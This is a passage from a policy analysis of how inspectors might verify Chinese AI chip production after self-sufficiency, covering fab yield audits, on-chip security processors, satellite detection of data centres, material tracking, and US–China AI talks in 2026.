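| Chips that show signs of tampering | No | Yes | High, 1–5 years |
| Chips with a built-in or attached compliance processor | No | Yes | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Satellite and infrared images | No | No | High, under 1 year |
| Spies, leaks and financial intelligence | No | No | High, under 1 year |
| Tracking parts and materials | Yes, for anything still imported | Not for imports | Medium, 1–3 years |

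They have low confidence in most of these ratings and assume that governments are as determined to limit AI risks as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. For fab inspection, this assumes away the hardest part, which is getting China to agree. The "high" rating means only that installing cameras and counting wafers is technically easy.

### How would inspectors audit a fab?

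Scher and Thiergart's version of fab inspection includes human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and audits of stock. A full audit could work like this:

1. The state declares every fab and packaging plant, and inspectors list the tools in each.
2. Cameras cover the places where blank wafers enter the fab, and inspectors record the number marked on each wafer.
3. Inspectors follow the wafers to the test station, where a machine touches each die with electrical probes to find out whether it works.
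4. They count the working dies that go to packaging and watch the fab destroy the others.
5. They enter the finished chips in a registry and later check that the chips reached the declared data centres.

Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a yield of 40%. It should have 240,000 working dies, and inspectors find that many at the packaging plant. But if the true yield was 50%, the fab made 300,000. The other 60,000 could have left the fab unrecorded, and every wafer and declared chip would still be accounted for.

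If each chip uses two dies and a quarter of packages fail, 60,000 dies would make about 22,500 AI chips. Each percentage point of error in the yield hides another 6,000 dies, so inspectors have to measure the yield themselves.

Inspectors could estimate the share of working dies by testing a random sample, but the sample would need to be large. Testing 1,000 dies gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is more than 18,000 dies across the whole population. Testing 10,000 still leaves a margin of about 1 point, or 6,000 dies. The real margins would be wider because dies on the same wafer often fail together.

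Testing the dies that the fab reports as faulty would be cheaper. In the example, the fab has reported 360,000 dies as faulty when only 300,000 are. If it leaves the other 60,000 in the reject pile to collect later, one in six dies in the pile works. A random sample of 30 would then have a more than 99% chance of including at least one working die.

If the fab has already taken the 60,000 dies away, the reject pile will be 60,000 short. The fab could make up the shortfall with faulty dies from elsewhere, but it would have to ruin at least 1,000 wafers that inspectors hadn't counted. The wafer count and the reject count therefore support each other.

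This only works if inspectors can test a die without relying on the fab's own software, which could report working dies as faulty. Inspectors would need to know something about the chip's design, which Huawei would want to keep secret. The two sides would also have to agree on what "faulty" means, because a die with a few broken sections can still go into a slower AI chip. The simplest rule would be to count every die as usable until inspectors have seen the fab destroy it.

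A plant can also hide chips by overstating how many fail in packaging. If the 240,000 declared dies go into 120,000 packages and the plant reports that a quarter fail, it should ship 90,000 chips. If only 15% really fail, it has 102,000 and can hide 12,000. Errors in counting unfinished wafers could hide chips too. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes five months to turn them into chips has the equivalent of 50,000 wafers in production. A 2% error in that count could hide 1,000 wafers, or 24,000 working dies at a 40% yield.

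During the Cold War, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart cite the START arms-control treaty as a precedent for monitoring what goes in and out of data centres. Chips are easier to sneak past a gate than missiles, since the silicon in 60,000 large dies weighs no more than about 130 kilograms and could fit in one van. Chip inspectors would therefore need cameras and counts at each stage of production, which would show them far more of the factory than watching the gates would.

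### Can outsiders trust security features in Chinese chips?

Inspectors could ask China to build security features into its chips instead of watching every chip. One proposal, FlexHEG, puts a second, simpler processor next to the AI chip inside a sealed case. This processor can monitor what goes in and out of the AI chip. It could count the AI chip's calculations, limit which other chips it connects to, or stop it from running without a valid licence. Opening the case would disable the AI chip.

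Ansari rated 20 hardware measures as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". He found that the measures treaties need most are the least mature. Counting calculations on the chip, for example, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart's "Medium" rating looks more optimistic, but they assume that governments would put large resources behind the work.

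The features needn't take up much of a chip. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters that track calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who can change the chip's firmware (its built-in software) may be able to interfere with them.

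It is harder to make a security processor that both countries trust. The United States will suspect that one designed by Huawei and made by SMIC can be secretly switched off, and China will suspect that one made by an American company can be used to spy on its data centres or shut them down. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of security risks in the H20. Ansari discusses open-source designs that both countries could read, but a published design doesn't prove that a fab followed it.

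Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine the designs, then test a few finished chips chosen at random. This would need strict rules to stop the experts from leaking what they learned. Inspectors could also attach the sealed case and processor to existing chips. That would suit Chinese chips well, because the fab wouldn't have to change its process and a trusted third country could make the extra processor. Inspectors would still need to know where each chip was and have access to it once.

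China would have physical control of the chips and could spend billions of dollars defeating the features. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors seal equipment for a similar reason: a state can always cut a seal, but it can't easily hide that from the next inspector.

Ansari cites an estimate that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began at the start of 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI Futures Project's forecasts for China's domestic immersion scanners centre on about 2035, so the features might become common only shortly before China could do without foreign scanners. Negotiators would have to start while foreign suppliers still gave them some leverage.

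Inspectors could avoid many of these problems by limiting how chips connect to each other. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a finished model, but the groups could not work together efficiently to train a new one. Inspectors would have to check the cables and networking equipment, but they wouldn't need to see any code or trust the company that made the chips.

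### What could outsiders find without permission?

AI chips need power and cooling no matter who makes them, so substitution has little effect on the search for data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. Infrared images can help because a data centre that runs constantly stays at much the same temperature all day. Scher and Thiergart think searches may work for sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but they wouldn't rely on such searches because a state could hide its chips among other computers.

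Better chips will make hidden data centres harder to find by satellite. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the work of 100,000 H100s would need 32 megawatts after three years and 12 after five. The five-year figure is close to the 10 megawatts below which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite searches become unreliable. Chinese chips may improve more slowly while China has no EUV machines, which would keep its hidden data centres detectable for longer.

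Analysts also can't tell from power use alone whether a site is training AI models or forecasting the weather. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it gives false alarms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 5% of them, investigators would have 25 false alarms to check, and they couldn't go inside the sites without the state's consent.

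A state could also generate its own power to avoid drawing attention on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s, though the site would still give off heat. A search for working data centres would also miss chips stored in a warehouse, so a state could secretly stockpile them and switch them on later.

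Human sources could fill some of these gaps. An engineer who knew a fab's true yield would be more useful to inspectors than any satellite image. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking large payments and the hundreds to thousands of experts who can design or make advanced chips. Both would become harder under full substitution, because a Chinese chipmaker could pay a Chinese toolmaker through a state bank without leaving a record abroad, and far more Chinese engineers would have these skills and an ordinary reason to work in a fab.

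Scher and Thiergart think that international rules and whistleblowers may be enough to detect a secretly built chip supply chain. But a self-sufficient China could instead divert chips from its legal supply chain. Fewer people would have to know, and most workers in that supply chain could do their normal jobs without noticing anything unusual.

### Tracking the parts and materials that China still imports

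China could make all its own chips, memory and tools and still import some of what goes into them, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. If each wafer needed 40 coats of 2 millilitres, a Japanese company that sold a fab 1,000 litres would know the fab had enough for about 12,500 wafers. Photoresist also spoils in storage, so fabs can't stockpile it for many years as they can scanners.

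The figure is only an upper limit on the number of wafers and doesn't show which chips they carry. Scher and Thiergart similarly say it is unclear whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. A fab can use the same photoresist for memory and phone processors. Tracking would work better for parts that only advanced tools need, such as the lenses in an immersion scanner, but those are also the parts China most wants to replace.

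China also controls some materials, as a major supplier of gallium, germanium and antimony, which other countries use in products from chips to military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for these minerals on 24 November 2026. If the United States asked its allies for records of materials sold to Chinese fabs, China could demand similar information from American buyers. An agreement to share both sets of records might be easier to reach than one on fab inspections, but it would reveal much less.

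### Why would a self-sufficient state agree to inspections?

China might accept inspectors in return for sending its own to the United States. But a fair exchange would be hard to arrange, because TSMC makes most of the leading American AI chips in Taiwan. Washington can't give Chinese inspectors access to a Taiwanese fab, and Taiwan would have strong reasons to refuse. The United States could instead offer access to fabs on its own territory and to American data centres. China would then learn how many chips the United States was using, even if it couldn't watch TSMC make them in Taiwan.

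Fear of the other side's AI could be a stronger motive, because a government worried about a rival's secret project may accept inspections at home in exchange for seeing what the rival is doing. Former US officials argued in July that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China could learn about the United States in the same way. But a government that thinks it is about to win the race has less reason to accept limits. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

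Access to American chips is already losing value as an incentive, and a country that had completed substitution wouldn't need them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own industry. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

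China still wants other things that the United States can offer. The Straits Times reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the November rule that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Beijing might therefore accept some inspections in exchange for a promise of no new controls, especially before substitution is complete.

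After substitution, China might want to sell its own AI chips abroad. Importing countries could then insist that the chips come from inspected fabs. This would give China a commercial reason to let inspectors into the fabs that make chips for export, though it could keep others closed. Buyers would also have to turn down cheaper uninspected chips, which a country short of computing power might not do.

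China would have serious objections to fab audits. Chipmakers guard their yields even from friendly competitors, but inspectors would need to know them for an audit to work. Inspectors would also learn which fabs mattered most and which tools they were short of. The United States could use that information to tighten export controls, or to choose targets for sabotage in a crisis. American companies would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through compute.

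An agreement could limit what inspectors see. They could count sealed boxes of wafers and test rejected dies without learning the temperatures, chemicals or machine settings the fab uses. A joint team could calculate the yield inside the fab and report only whether the fab's declaration was accurate. But a cheater could exploit each restriction. For example, if inspectors can't open the boxes, they can't be sure what is in them.

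A state can also withdraw its consent to inspections. North Korea has had no international inspectors since 2009, and its enrichment plants have kept running. If China expelled inspectors, that would at least be a clear warning. Other governments would still have the last count of tools, wafers and chips, but it would become less accurate every month, with no foreign suppliers whose data could update it.

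### Are chips part of the US–China AI dialogue?

The US and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, but nothing they have published suggests they are discussing how to count or inspect chips. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, United Daily News reports.

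Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and made the arrangement more formal. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet again by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its stated purpose is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). China's Foreign Ministry described the same two items (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

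The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

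United Daily News reported that the second session would take place on 27 November. There appears to be no public account of what it covered.

The two governments discuss chips as a trade dispute. The United States announced its latest restrictions on AI chips and rented computing power days before the Shenzhen summit. China's Commerce Ministry said they violated what the two leaders had agreed, and warned of countermeasures. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and is led by the same people, negotiators could easily connect the two subjects. They would probably start with which chips American companies may sell, since they already argue about that, rather than with how many chips SMIC makes.

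Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents but no broad agreement on governing AI. McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that to set up such a system, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, agree with the other on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the task.

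A fab audit would need similar preparation, including domestic reporting rules, agreed definitions and specialists who can protect secret information. The incident channel could help both governments develop some of these without letting anyone into a factory. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs and the trade truce as the main unresolved issues.
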